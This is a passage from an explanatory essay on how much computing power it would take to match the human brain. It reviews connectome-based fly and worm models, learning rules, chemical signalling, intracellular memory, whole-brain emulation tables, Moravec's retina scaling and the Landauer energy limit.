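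The connectome fixed which cells were connected and the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types. Training adjusted the remaining 734 values, including how quickly each type of cell responded. The researchers trained 50 versions to estimate motion in film sequences, without using recordings from real neurons. They then compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies.

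For all 32 cell types whose preference was known, the median prediction of the ten models correctly showed whether the cell responded more to light or to dark. The models also identified the fly's main motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5, and correctly predicted that the cells feeding into them weren't sensitive to direction. They got the response of one type, Tm4, wrong.

The score of 32 out of 32 is due more to the wiring than to the training. Versions of the model with random values for the cells and synapses also predicted light and dark preferences well, as long as they used the real connectome. But they were poor at predicting which cells detect motion and in which direction. Those predictions required units with suitable timing, which the model learned by training on the task.

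Lappalainen and colleagues also tested whether the model needed different types of cells. Treating the four subtypes of T4 as one type, and those of T5 as another, did not worsen its predictions. Treating all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another made the predictions about as poor as those of the random versions. A model of this circuit can usually leave out a cell's shape, but it can't give every cell the same properties.

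A version could do the task well without working as the fly does. One type of T4 cell prefers upward motion. The versions that got this right had an average error of 5.297 on the motion task, while a group in which the same cell preferred downward motion had an error of 5.316, less than half a percent worse. In the second group, two of the cells that feed into T4 had swapped their preferences for light and dark. An engineer could use either group to detect motion, but a neuroscientist would have to record from a particular cell to learn what it does.

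The fly models may work so well partly because many neurons in the fly's visual system are small enough for one voltage to describe the whole cell fairly accurately. Lappalainen and colleagues gave a separate voltage to each section of CT1, a very large neuron whose parts act almost independently. Human pyramidal cells have long dendrites that can behave differently from the cell body, so the fly models' success doesn't show that one voltage per cell would be enough for them.

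Sparse connections help as well. The researchers trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then gave new networks the same connections and trained them on the same task. The responses of matching units in the old and new networks had a typical correlation of 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. With fewer connections there are fewer ways to do the task, so training is more likely to find the one the original network used. Adding rough measurements of connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 even in dense networks.

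Other researchers have started to use and simplify these models. One group used Shiu and colleagues' simulation to identify neurons that control walking. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyses the fly's wiring with a linear model, in which doubling the input doubles the response. It finds that the activity consists largely of small, independent circuits, but experimenters still have to stimulate real neurons to learn how signals spread across the brain. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, whose co-authors include Shiu, a single graphics processor could simulate an insect-sized nervous system.

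### Why is the worm still unfinished?

The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades. Yet Stephen Larson told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues describe later models that use the worm's wiring, control a simulated body and reproduce specific behaviours. One of the most advanced, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement, but its synapses have fixed strengths, so it can't learn.

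Even if every worm neuron needed a network as demanding as the one the Jerusalem group trained, all 302 together would take about 6e12 FLOP/s, around 6% of what a single V100 can do. Computing power is therefore not the obstacle.

Missing data is a more plausible explanation. A wiring diagram doesn't specify how strong each synapse is or which channels each cell has. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers very rarely have both the wiring and recordings of activity from the same animal, and that many different sets of parameter values can often fit the recordings alone. The three-cell model of the crab circuit shows how large this problem can be, and the worm has about 100 times as many neurons as that model.

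The worm's neurons may also be harder to simplify than the fly's, as Byrnes would expect in such a small nervous system. Larson's experience with the worm makes him doubt that very simple units, such as integrate-and-fire neurons, will be enough. Recent experiments found that the worm's wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads. Shiu and colleagues attribute this to chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

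People have judged fly and worm models by different standards, so it is less odd than it seems that a simple model should work for a fly and not for a worm with about 400 times fewer neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether certain cells took part in feeding and grooming, while Larson wanted a model to reproduce the worm's behaviour as a whole. Nobody has met Larson's standard for the fly either, and a worm model that crawls correctly would be a success by the standard used for the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard way to evaluate its models, and want tests that include behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference.

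The worm therefore seems hard to model more because data are missing than because its neurons are complex, but the two causes are hard to separate, since complex neurons have more properties to measure. Complexity would be the better explanation if simple models still failed after researchers had measured the synapses, the cells' responses and the chemical signals in the same animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting this kind of data from worms, young zebrafish and flies to find out which details matter.

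### A chip with nothing hidden

More complete data might still leave that question open. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, the old processor in Carlsmith's example, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, which produced about 1.6 gigabytes of data per second.

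In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled single transistors in the chip, much as neuroscientists destroy part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. According to the magazine Communications of the ACM, disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for another 186 it stopped only one. Jonas and Kording knew how the chip works, so they knew that no transistor has the job of running a particular game. A neuroscientist who found a cell in an animal whose loss had such a specific effect might be tempted to call it the Donkey Kong neuron.

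Disabling any one of the remaining 1,564 transistors, nearly 45% of the total, stopped none of the games. But an engineer might not be able to remove all of them, because some might be needed only by other programs, and some might back each other up, as overlapping ion channels might in a neuron.

Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, agreed that it is very hard to work out what a circuit does by inspecting its components. But he thought the comparison was unfair to neuroscience, where many researchers have spent decades developing specialised tools and theories. He compared the situation to early astronomy, when people had plenty of data on the planets' movements but no theory of gravity to explain them.

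The study is about understanding a circuit, which isn't necessary for making a working copy. The simulated chip ran all three games even though researchers couldn't explain how by analyzing it. Similarly, a very detailed simulation of a worm could behave correctly without researchers knowing which of its details were necessary. To find out, they would have to remove details, separately and in combination, and check whether the simulated worm could still do everything it did before. They could run far more of these tests on a simulation than on an animal, which is one reason to build a detailed model even if simple neurons eventually turn out to be enough.

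### Successes that researchers chose to look for

Larson's worry that researchers publish the cases where simple models work applies to the retina, the crab's stomach, the locust's escape and the fly's feeding, which are not a random sample of what brains do. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding because researchers already knew its sensory cells and motor neurons and had many earlier experiments to compare with the model. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection for similar reasons. These circuits are good tests because a wrong prediction is easy to notice, but circuits chosen this way tend to have a short path from the senses to an action.

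The retina is also unusual in that its signals travel mostly in one direction, its cells have fewer connections than cortical cells, and it probably changes less with experience. It lacks the long apical dendrites that provide much of the evidence for complex neurons. Partly for these reasons, Carlsmith is cautious about scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Marblestone thinks selection weakens the evidence from sensory and motor circuits but doesn't eliminate it.

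Researchers have also had some success with circuits further from the senses. In 2007 Dong Song and colleagues recorded spikes in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, while rats did a memory task. Their model used the spikes entering one region to predict those leaving it, millisecond by millisecond, and they reported about 95% accuracy. As with the Jerusalem network's "99% accuracy", the percentage means little unless we know how many of the actual spikes the model predicted.

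Eliasmith built networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, simulated in one-millisecond time steps, that recognise numbers and predict sequences. They show that simple spiking units can do more than reflexes. But he designed them to do those tasks, so they don't show that a person's cortex would keep working if its neurons became equally simple.

Selection can also make simple models look worse than they are, because a low score in a published comparison may only mean that nobody has found the right simple model yet. Carlsmith points out that better predictions don't necessarily require more FLOPs, and the small Branch-ELM neuron is an example. Some of the circuits that simple models have so far failed to reproduce could need complex neurons, while others could have a task that nobody has described well enough to find a simpler model.

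## Whether learning and chemical signals add to the count

Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s comes from counting fast electrical signalling, in which spikes arrive at synapses with fixed weights and neurons either fire or don't. He thinks the same range is wide enough to cover the brain's other processes, such as the synaptic changes behind learning, the chemicals that spread between cells, electrical synapses, glia and electric fields. For each of these, and for anything a neuron stores inside itself, we need to know whether the brain's tasks depend on it and how much computation reproducing it would take. Following a suggestion from Amodei, Carlsmith treats these questions separately, because a process can be indispensable and still add almost nothing to the total.

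An estimate for all of the brain's tasks has to include learning, because picking up a new skill is one of those tasks. But some tasks don't depend on learning. Someone who can already tie their shoes doesn't have to learn anything to do it again, and many tasks are over before the slower changes in the brain take effect.

### How modellers represent learning

The best-known models of learning are Hebbian rules, which change a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it. In one version, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the weight rises if a spike arrives just before the receiving cell fires and falls if it arrives just after. Many models add a third factor, such as a burst of dopamine after a success:

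$$\Delta w = \eta \, e \, M$$

Here η sets the speed of learning, M is the third factor, and e is the eligibility trace, a fading record of how recently the two cells were active together. Because the trace fades gradually, a late reward can still strengthen the synapses that contributed to it. Carlsmith estimates that a Hebbian rule takes 3 to 5 FLOPs per update.

Engineers usually train artificial networks by gradient descent, which calculates how each weight contributed to the network's error and adjusts the weight to reduce it. This takes about as much arithmetic as running the network, so learning roughly doubles the total. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain could do anything similar, but three of the experts Carlsmith interviewed favoured estimates in this range. Some methods also use the curvature of the error and need far more computation, but Christiano thought it extremely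 implausible that the brain uses them.

All these rules can work with a single number per synapse, but real synapses contain a lot of chemical machinery. Benna and Fusi (2015) propose a use for it in *Computational principles of biological memory*. The more easily a synapse changes, the better it records new memories, but the sooner it overwrites old ones. If each synapse has only two possible strengths, the number of memories a network can hold grows at best with the square root of the number of synapses, so 10,000 times as many synapses would hold at most 100 times as many memories.

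Benna and Fusi's solution is to give each synapse a chain of hidden variables. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes, in which the liquid level in the first beaker is the synaptic weight. Learning adds or removes liquid there, and the change slowly spreads along the row. If $u_k$ is the level in beaker k, $C_k$ the beaker's area and g the width of a tube, then

$$C_k\,\frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1,k}\,(u_{k-1}-u_k) + g_{k,k+1}\,(u_{k+1}-u_k)$$

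Each beaker has twice the area of the one before it, and each tube is half as wide as the last, so each level takes about four times as long to settle. If the first took one second, the sixteenth would take about 34 years. Liquid also flows back towards the first beaker, so old changes continue to affect the weight after newer ones have faded. With this design, the number of memories that can be stored grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses. That result applies to random, unrelated memories and an ideal observer who can read every synapse, so a brain might benefit less.

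According to the 2024 review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, all theories of how synapses retain memories share the idea that synapses are complex systems in their own right. But simulating complex synapses doesn't necessarily take much more computation. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is 2 to 30 times as much as a model with one number per synapse. He cites a 2018 study in which adding 30 variables to each synapse reportedly made the program take only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Updating the slow variables less often could save computation. If a program updated each beaker a quarter as often as the one before it, the chain would need only about a third more updates than the first beaker alone.

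### Updating at every step or at every spike

Carlsmith doesn't expect learning to push the total outside his range, partly because many lasting changes in the brain are rare or slow. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappeared over two weeks, and a similar share formed. If 5% of the human brain's 1e14 synapses changed in that time, there would be about 4 million changes per second. Even at a million FLOPs per change, a model would need only 4e12 FLOP/s, less than half the bottom of his range.

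However, as Carlsmith points out, a weight that rarely changes can depend on quantities that change all the time. A rule based on spike timing has to distinguish intervals of a few milliseconds even if the synapse takes an hour to grow stronger. The amount of computation therefore depends on how often a model has to update those quantities. Suppose that each update takes 5 FLOPs and that each of 1e14 synapses receives one spike per second:

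| When the program updates each synapse | Updates per second | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| When a spike arrives | 1 | 5e14 FLOP/s |
| Every millisecond | 1,000 | 5e17 FLOP/s |
| Every tenth of a millisecond | 10,000 | 5e18 FLOP/s |

The same learning rule can therefore fall in the middle of Carlsmith's range or well above the top of it. A program can skip the steps between spikes if it can calculate what would have happened in them. For example, an eligibility trace that fades at a fixed rate is multiplied by $e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$ over a silent period Δt, where τ is the decay time constant. The program can apply that factor once instead of updating the trace a thousand times.

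Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, tried this with a learning rule that originally ran at every time step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a synapse from a neuron that fires three times a second receives a spike only about every 3,000 steps, but a neuron with 10,000 such synapses receives one about every 0.03 milliseconds. The team therefore updated neurons at every step and synapses only when spikes arrived. Each neuron stored a record of its recent activity and error signals, which the program used to calculate the postponed synapse updates.

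The new version learned about as well as the original on both comparison tasks, even though tiny rounding differences sometimes made a neuron fire in only one version, after which the spike patterns drifted apart. The new version also learned to classify handwritten digits, and simulations of it ran with up to 2 million neurons. So although the original program updated every synapse at every step, the learning rule did not require it.

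The saving can be smaller than the table suggests, because the program may have to work through part of the stored record when a spike arrives. If each spike affected learning for 20 milliseconds, and the program had to step through that period one millisecond at a time, the total would be 1e16 FLOP/s. This is 20 times the total for a single update per spike, but one-fiftieth of the total for updating every synapse every millisecond.

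Carlsmith's best guess is that learning takes 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, the same range he uses for transmitting the spike. He considers this one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate. Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also adjust its ion channels as it learns. There are many more channels than synapses, so a model that had to adjust each channel separately would need much more computation.

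### Chemicals that spread between cells

Many of the chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons are neuropeptides. These small chains of amino acids drift through the fluid between cells and can affect neurons some distance away. A nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide.

These chemicals affect how an animal behaves. Carlsmith cites Koch's example of hearing stealthy footsteps at night, which makes your heart pound and puts your senses on alert. A model without neuromodulators might transmit every spike correctly but never enter that state.

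But such a signal might need little computation. Suppose a model includes 100 different chemicals, each of which makes every neuron fire more or less readily, and updates these effects ten times a second. At one FLOP per adjustment, 1e11 neurons would need

$$100 \times 10 \times 10^{11} = 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

which is a thousandth of the top of Carlsmith's range. Calculating the concentrations would add little, because neighbouring cells share them. The total stays low because the signals change slowly and one signal serves many cells, and neither property makes the signals less important.

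The calculation assumes that each chemical has a simple effect. Marblestone told Carlsmith that it is hard to rule out a large combined effect from many slow processes. Marder noted that slow and fast processes interact, and that neuroscientists separate them partly because of the limits of their experiments and computers. If a chemical changed which patterns of input made a neuron fire, the model might need a more complicated neuron, which would account for most of the extra computation.

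### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

Some neuropeptides act faster than this picture suggests, at least in worms. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time in the heads of 113 worms while recording calcium in the other neurons. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, activating one neuron reliably produced a response in the other.

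The researchers compared the results with a simulation based on the worm's wiring diagram. The simulation included indirect routes as well as direct connections, but it predicted the sizes of the responses poorly. Some neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response, and many directly connected pairs showed no reliable effect. The predictions were still poor after the researchers fitted the strength and sign of each connection to their measurements.

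To find out how much of the difference came from chemicals released outside synapses, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms. These worms lacked a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some neuromodulators in the normal way. The wiring diagram predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still not well. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron responded in normal worms but reliably did not in the mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. Their signals travelled about as quickly as those of other pairs, some in less than a second.

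The size of the mismatch is uncertain. The simulation's other assumptions could be wrong, and the genetically modified worms moved much less than normal ones even before the researchers immobilised them for recording. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on the simulation. One neuron, RID, strongly activated three types of neuron that it reaches only through weak, indirect connections, and in the modified worms those responses shrank or disappeared.

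Randi and colleagues' results weaken the argument that neuropeptides can be ignored because they are slow, but they don't imply that modelling the worm takes much computation. The head has 188 neurons, which form about 35,000 pairs if each direction counts separately. Even with 10 FLOPs per pair every millisecond, a model would need only 3.5e8 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a V100 can do. Finding out which cells affect each other is harder, because a wiring diagram doesn't show these signals. The signals may also be slower, weaker or more local in a mammal, whose brain is much larger.

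### Gap junctions, glia and electric fields

Electrical synapses, or gap junctions, could need a lot of computation even if they play only a minor role. They pass current continuously in both directions, so Eliasmith suggests updating them at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each gap junction would need 1,000 updates per second, while a chemical synapse typically receives one spike per second. If there were one gap junction for every 100 chemical synapses, or 1e12 in total, they would need 2e15 FLOP/s at two FLOPs per update. That would add a lot to a low estimate but make little difference to one near 1e17.

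Gap junctions contribute to some tasks. In the mouse retina, a network of electrically connected cells helps detect the leading edge of a moving object. But the current through a gap junction is roughly proportional to the voltage difference across it, which makes it easy to calculate. Marblestone added that some of these connections are so fast that modellers treat the joined cells as a single neuron, which would save computation.

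The best evidence that glia play a role in behaviour comes from astrocytes, star-shaped cells that wrap around synapses. In zebrafish, astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's actions are failing, then make it change its behaviour. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so even if every glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, the total would only about double. Astrocytes may have more connections than neurons, which could raise this figure. But by one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which Carlsmith takes as a sign that neurons do most of the signalling.

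The electric fields that active neurons produce have a less certain role. In one experiment, a wave of activity crossed a cut between two pieces of hippocampal tissue, which suggests that a field can carry a signal without a physical connection. But the fields typically change a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire. If only a field's average effect on a group of neurons mattered, a model could represent that effect with one number per group.

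Carlsmith's best guess is that none of these signals adds substantially to his estimate, mainly because computational neuroscientists generally treat them as secondary. He acknowledges that this view could come from outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues give that concern some support, reporting that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, that neuropeptides are very hard to track across a brain, and that the importance of gap junctions and glia is still poorly understood. The arguments about speed and the number of cells are therefore better reasons for a low estimate than most modellers' choice to leave these signals out.

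### Memory inside a single cell

All the learning models described so far store memories in synapses, but some memories may be stored inside the cell. The best-known evidence comes from eyeblink conditioning. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye after a fixed delay, it learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum control the timing. They normally inhibit the cells that lead to a blink, and after training they pause their firing at the right moment.

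Purkinje cells are involved in this task. *Neural circuits encode prior knowledge of temporal statistics* describes how researchers used light to make these cells fire more in trained mice when the cells would normally pause. The learned blink disappeared or became much weaker, but the reflex to the puff itself was unaffected.

In the usual explanation, the timing comes from the cells that send signals to the Purkinje cell. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* describes models in which those cells respond to the tone after many different delays. The Purkinje cell can then learn when to pause by changing the strength of the synapses that are active at the right time.

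Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested this in ferrets by stimulating the fibres that connect directly to the Purkinje cell. This bypassed the cells that could have supplied different delays, so the input contained no pattern from which to learn the interval. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time. They kept this timing when the researchers blocked nearby inhibitory cells, and the researchers concluded that the mechanism is inside the Purkinje cell. Researchers have not identified this mechanism. One hypothesis, according to *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, is that the first signal starts a chain of chemical reactions, and training adjusts how long the chain takes.

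More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Classical conditioning of Purkinje cell responses in vitro* (Gornov, Moulin and Johansson, 2026) tried a similar procedure in slices of mouse brain. After about 220 pairings of the two signals, the Purkinje cells fired less during the first, but the reduction wasn't timed to the interval between them. The recordings may have been too short for the cells to learn the timing. *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning* (Gornov, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and concluded that no single mechanism explains this kind of learning. Only three of the studies both interfered with Purkinje cells and measured changes in them, so it is hard to tell which changes cause the learning.

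Even if the memory is inside the cell, reproducing it might take little computation. A model could store the interval as a number and start a timer when the first signal arrives. If every neuron in the brain had a timer that took 10 FLOPs per millisecond, the total would be 1e15 FLOP/s. If each of 1e14 synapses needed its own timer, the total would be 1e17 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per millisecond, but nothing in the ferret experiment suggests that synapses have timers.

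Neurons may also store information in the activity of their genes. Byrnes noted in the discussion of St Jules's post that even the detailed cell model the Jerusalem group imitated leaves this out, though he expects it to matter for simulating worms and not for human intelligence.

Ferrets have large brains and may still store memories inside Purkinje cells, which gives some reason to doubt that memory inside cells matters only in tiny nervous systems. This isn't a direct counterexample to Byrnes, who was mainly talking about the cortex and thalamus. But *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* also cites experiments on sea slugs and on cells from the mammalian hippocampus, in which some long-term memories didn't depend on lasting changes in synaptic strength. These results are harder to dismiss because the hippocampus is important for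 human memory, although they don't show that people use such memories to reason.

Gene activity changes slowly enough that modeling it takes little computation. A model that updated 20,000 genes in each of 1e11 neurons once a minute would make about 3e13 updates per second. Including the rest of the cell's chemistry could raise the total a lot. Carlsmith cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla that chemical reactions perform about a million computations per second in each neuron. At one FLOP each, that would be 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model could skip reactions that affect neither the signals a neuron sends nor what it learns, but nobody knows what share of the reactions could be skipped.

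## How much computing power each view implies

To turn an assumption about a neuron's essential function into an estimate for the whole brain, researchers pick a model that reproduces that function and multiply:

$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{number of parts} \times \text{FLOPs per update} \times \text{updates per second}$$

The parts of a brain model can be synapses, neurons, stretches of dendrite or molecules. A model with smaller parts has more of them and usually has to update them more often, because smaller parts usually change faster. Both increase the computing power required, so estimates for the same brain differ by 30 powers of ten.

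### From neurons to molecules

Most per-neuron figures in use come from *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004), which counts the operations needed to simulate one millisecond of each common model. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes four arithmetic operations and one comparison with the threshold. Variants with a second variable take up to 13 operations, and Izhikevich's own model takes 13. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 120 operations per step and needs ten steps per millisecond, for a total of 1,200 operations.

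Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom covered a much wider range in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), listing levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain, from the average activity of groups of neurons down to individual molecules. The first five rows of the table use the neuron models and imitations from earlier sections, for a brain of 1e11 neurons. The other eight come from Sandberg and Bostrom.

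| What the model reproduces | Calculation | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of spikes at synapses | 1e13 to 1e15 arrivals × 1 to 100 FLOPs | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Firing, with integrate-and-fire cells | 1e11 cells × 5 to 13 FLOPs × 1,000 steps | 5e14 to 1.3e15 |
| Firing, with Hodgkin-Huxley cells | 1e11 cells × 1,200 FLOPs × 1,000 ms | 1.2e17 |
| Output of the simulated rat cell, with a Branch-ELM neuron | 1e11 cells × 16,000 FLOPs × 1,000 steps | 1.6e18 |
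| Output of the same cell, with the seven-layer network | 1e11 cells × 1.8e7 FLOPs × 1,000 steps | about 2e21 |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 connections × 1 FLOP × 100 steps | 1e15 |
| Spiking neurons and all their connections | 1e15 connections × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 steps | 1e19 (printed as 1e18) |
| Electrical activity in each stretch of dendrite | 1e15 compartments × 1,000 FLOPs × 10,000 steps | 1e22 |
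| Concentrations of small molecules | 1e18 quantities × 1,000 FLOPs × 10,000 steps | 1e25 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 1e19 quantities × 1,000 FLOPs × 10,000 steps | 1e26 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e20 quantities × 1,000 FLOPs × 10,000 steps | 1e27 |
| Where the complexes are | 1e21 quantities × 1,000 FLOPs × 1e6 steps | 1e30 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e25 molecules × 1,000 FLOPs × 1e15 steps | 1e43 |

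Two of Sandberg and Bostrom's figures don't equal the product of the factors they list. Carlsmith noticed that the factors in the row for spiking neurons multiply to 1e19. In the row for stretches of dendrite, Sandberg and Bostrom describe the 1,000 FLOPs as the amount per millisecond, but to get 1e22 they must have counted it ten times per millisecond, once for every step. Counting it once per millisecond gives 1e21.

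An appendix to the roadmap contains a larger error in the other direction. It assumes 1e11 neurons with 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments each, and uses Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOPs per compartment to reach a total of 1.2e18 FLOP/s. But 1,200 FLOPs simulate a compartment for one millisecond, not one second, so the total should be 1.2e21 FLOP/s. The two estimates agree once both errors are corrected.

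Sandberg and Bostrom didn't need this much precision, because they wanted to forecast when computers would be powerful enough to emulate a brain. At the rate hardware was improving, a tenfold error moved the date by only about five years. They also polled the people at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most of whom seemed to expect that the right level of detail would lie between spiking neurons and small molecules. That leaves a range from 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith points out that the attendees were not a random sample.

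### How firm the rows are

The figure in the integrate-and-fire row depends on whether one-millisecond steps are short enough. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study in which networks of these cells needed steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly. With steps that short, at 5 FLOPs per step, simulating a brain of these cells would take 5e17 FLOP/s, more than the figure in the Hodgkin-Huxley row. But other simulations of the same kind of cell, such as Eliasmith's, do their tasks with one-millisecond steps.

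The gap between 13 and 1,200 FLOPs is doubtful for a similar reason. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how short the time steps must be for each model's solution to be accurate. They found that the leaky integrate-and-fire model needs the fewest computations, as expected, but that Izhikevich's model and the Hodgkin-Huxley model need about the same number as each other. So some of the hundredfold difference in the usual figures comes from accepting a rougher solution for one model than for the other.

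Izhikevich called the model that needs the least computing power one of the worst to use in simulations, because it can't fire in bursts, and it can't delay its spike when the input is weak, as most cortical cells do. His own model does both. However, his list of features describes what cells do when an experimenter injects current into them, and nobody knows how many of those behaviours the brain's tasks require.

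Carlsmith also estimated the computing power needed to run the original detailed model of the rat cell for every neuron, instead of the network that imitates it. He got 1e24 FLOP/s and marked it with a question mark. Beniaguev and colleagues had reported that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model, so he reasoned that the model must need roughly 1,000 times as many FLOPs.

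This estimate is probably much too high, because a difference in running time also reflects the software and the hardware, and graphics processors suit neural networks very well. We can instead count the arithmetic in the equations. The simulated cell has 639 dendritic segments. If each needs as much arithmetic as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the cell takes about 770,000 FLOPs per millisecond, which comes to about 8e19 FLOP/s for a brain. The cell has more types of channel than the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and its synapses also need some arithmetic, but these would have to multiply the total by more than 10,000 to reach 1e24. On this count, solving the detailed model directly might even take less arithmetic than running the seven-layer network that imitates it.

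Real simulations tend to use far more computing power than the equations require. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation of 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, on a supercomputer with a nominal speed of 1.15e13 FLOP/s. They put the computing power at half a million FLOP/s per neuron. But the machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so running in real time would have taken about 3e9 FLOP/s per neuron. Six Hodgkin-Huxley compartments should need about 7 million. Much of this 400-fold difference may be because synapses accounted for most of the load and processors rarely reach their nominal speed.

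### Moravec's retina

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec avoids the question of what a neuron does by starting with a piece of tissue whose job he thinks he knows. The retina reports edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

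$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \ \text{instructions/s}, \qquad 10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}\ \text{instructions/s}$$

An instruction isn't exactly a FLOP, but at this level of precision the difference hardly matters.

Moravec's figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He says this is probably not enough to simulate a real neuron, and that he has in mind very efficient programs that imitate about a thousand neurons at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar assumption in their row for groups of neurons, which has 1e8 groups of about 1,000 neurons each, and they get a similar answer. Because both figures assume that neurons don't need to be copied individually, neither is evidence that single neurons are simple.

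The calculation also assumes that the retina detects only edges and motion, and that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. The experiments on anticipation and adaptation show that the retina does more than Moravec allowed for. Under the second assumption, the estimate depends on how one measures size. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier version that scaled up by number of neurons and came to 1e13, a tenth of the later figure.

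In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith considers scaling estimates for the retina up to the whole brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use. Depending on the measure, the brain is between 1,000 and a million times the retina, so Moravec's billion instructions per second for the retina becomes 1e12 to 1e15 for the brain. Applying the same scaling to the deep networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. The upper end of that range is a hundred million times the lower end of Moravec's, though both ranges are scaled up from the retina.

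Carlsmith applied the same approach to the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier takes about 1e9 FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 1e10 FLOP/s. If recognising images uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and doing it as well as a person takes 100 times as much computation as the classifier uses, the whole brain would need 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith acknowledges that he made up both assumptions. He compares the first to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and I think that comparison shows that the method doesn't work.

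AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* estimates how many messages per second pass between the brain's neurons, then assumes that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to messages as a supercomputer. The result is about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether the two ratios are similar, and there is no obvious reason why they should be.

### What 20 watts allows

Physics sets a limit that doesn't depend on any model of a neuron. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature T and Boltzmann's constant k. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

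$$kT\ln 2 \approx (1.38\times10^{-23}) \times 310 \times 0.69 \approx 3\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Landauer's principle implies that erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3e-21 joules. Carlsmith divides the brain's power by this minimum and finds that the brain can't erase more than about 7e21 bits per second.

Converting bits erased into FLOPs requires an assumption about how the brain works. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one and discards the originals, which erases at least 8 bits. A brain that worked this way could do at most about 9e20 FLOP/s. If it erased about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, as the best digital multiplying circuits do, the limit would be about 1e19 FLOP/s.

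But a computation doesn't have to erase anything. A multiplier that keeps one of its two inputs loses no information, because dividing the product by that input gives the other. Finding the two prime factors of a large number also loses no information, because only one pair of primes gives that product, but it can take an enormous number of FLOPs. So a brain could, without breaking any law of physics, do work that a computer would need more than 7e21 FLOP/s to match.

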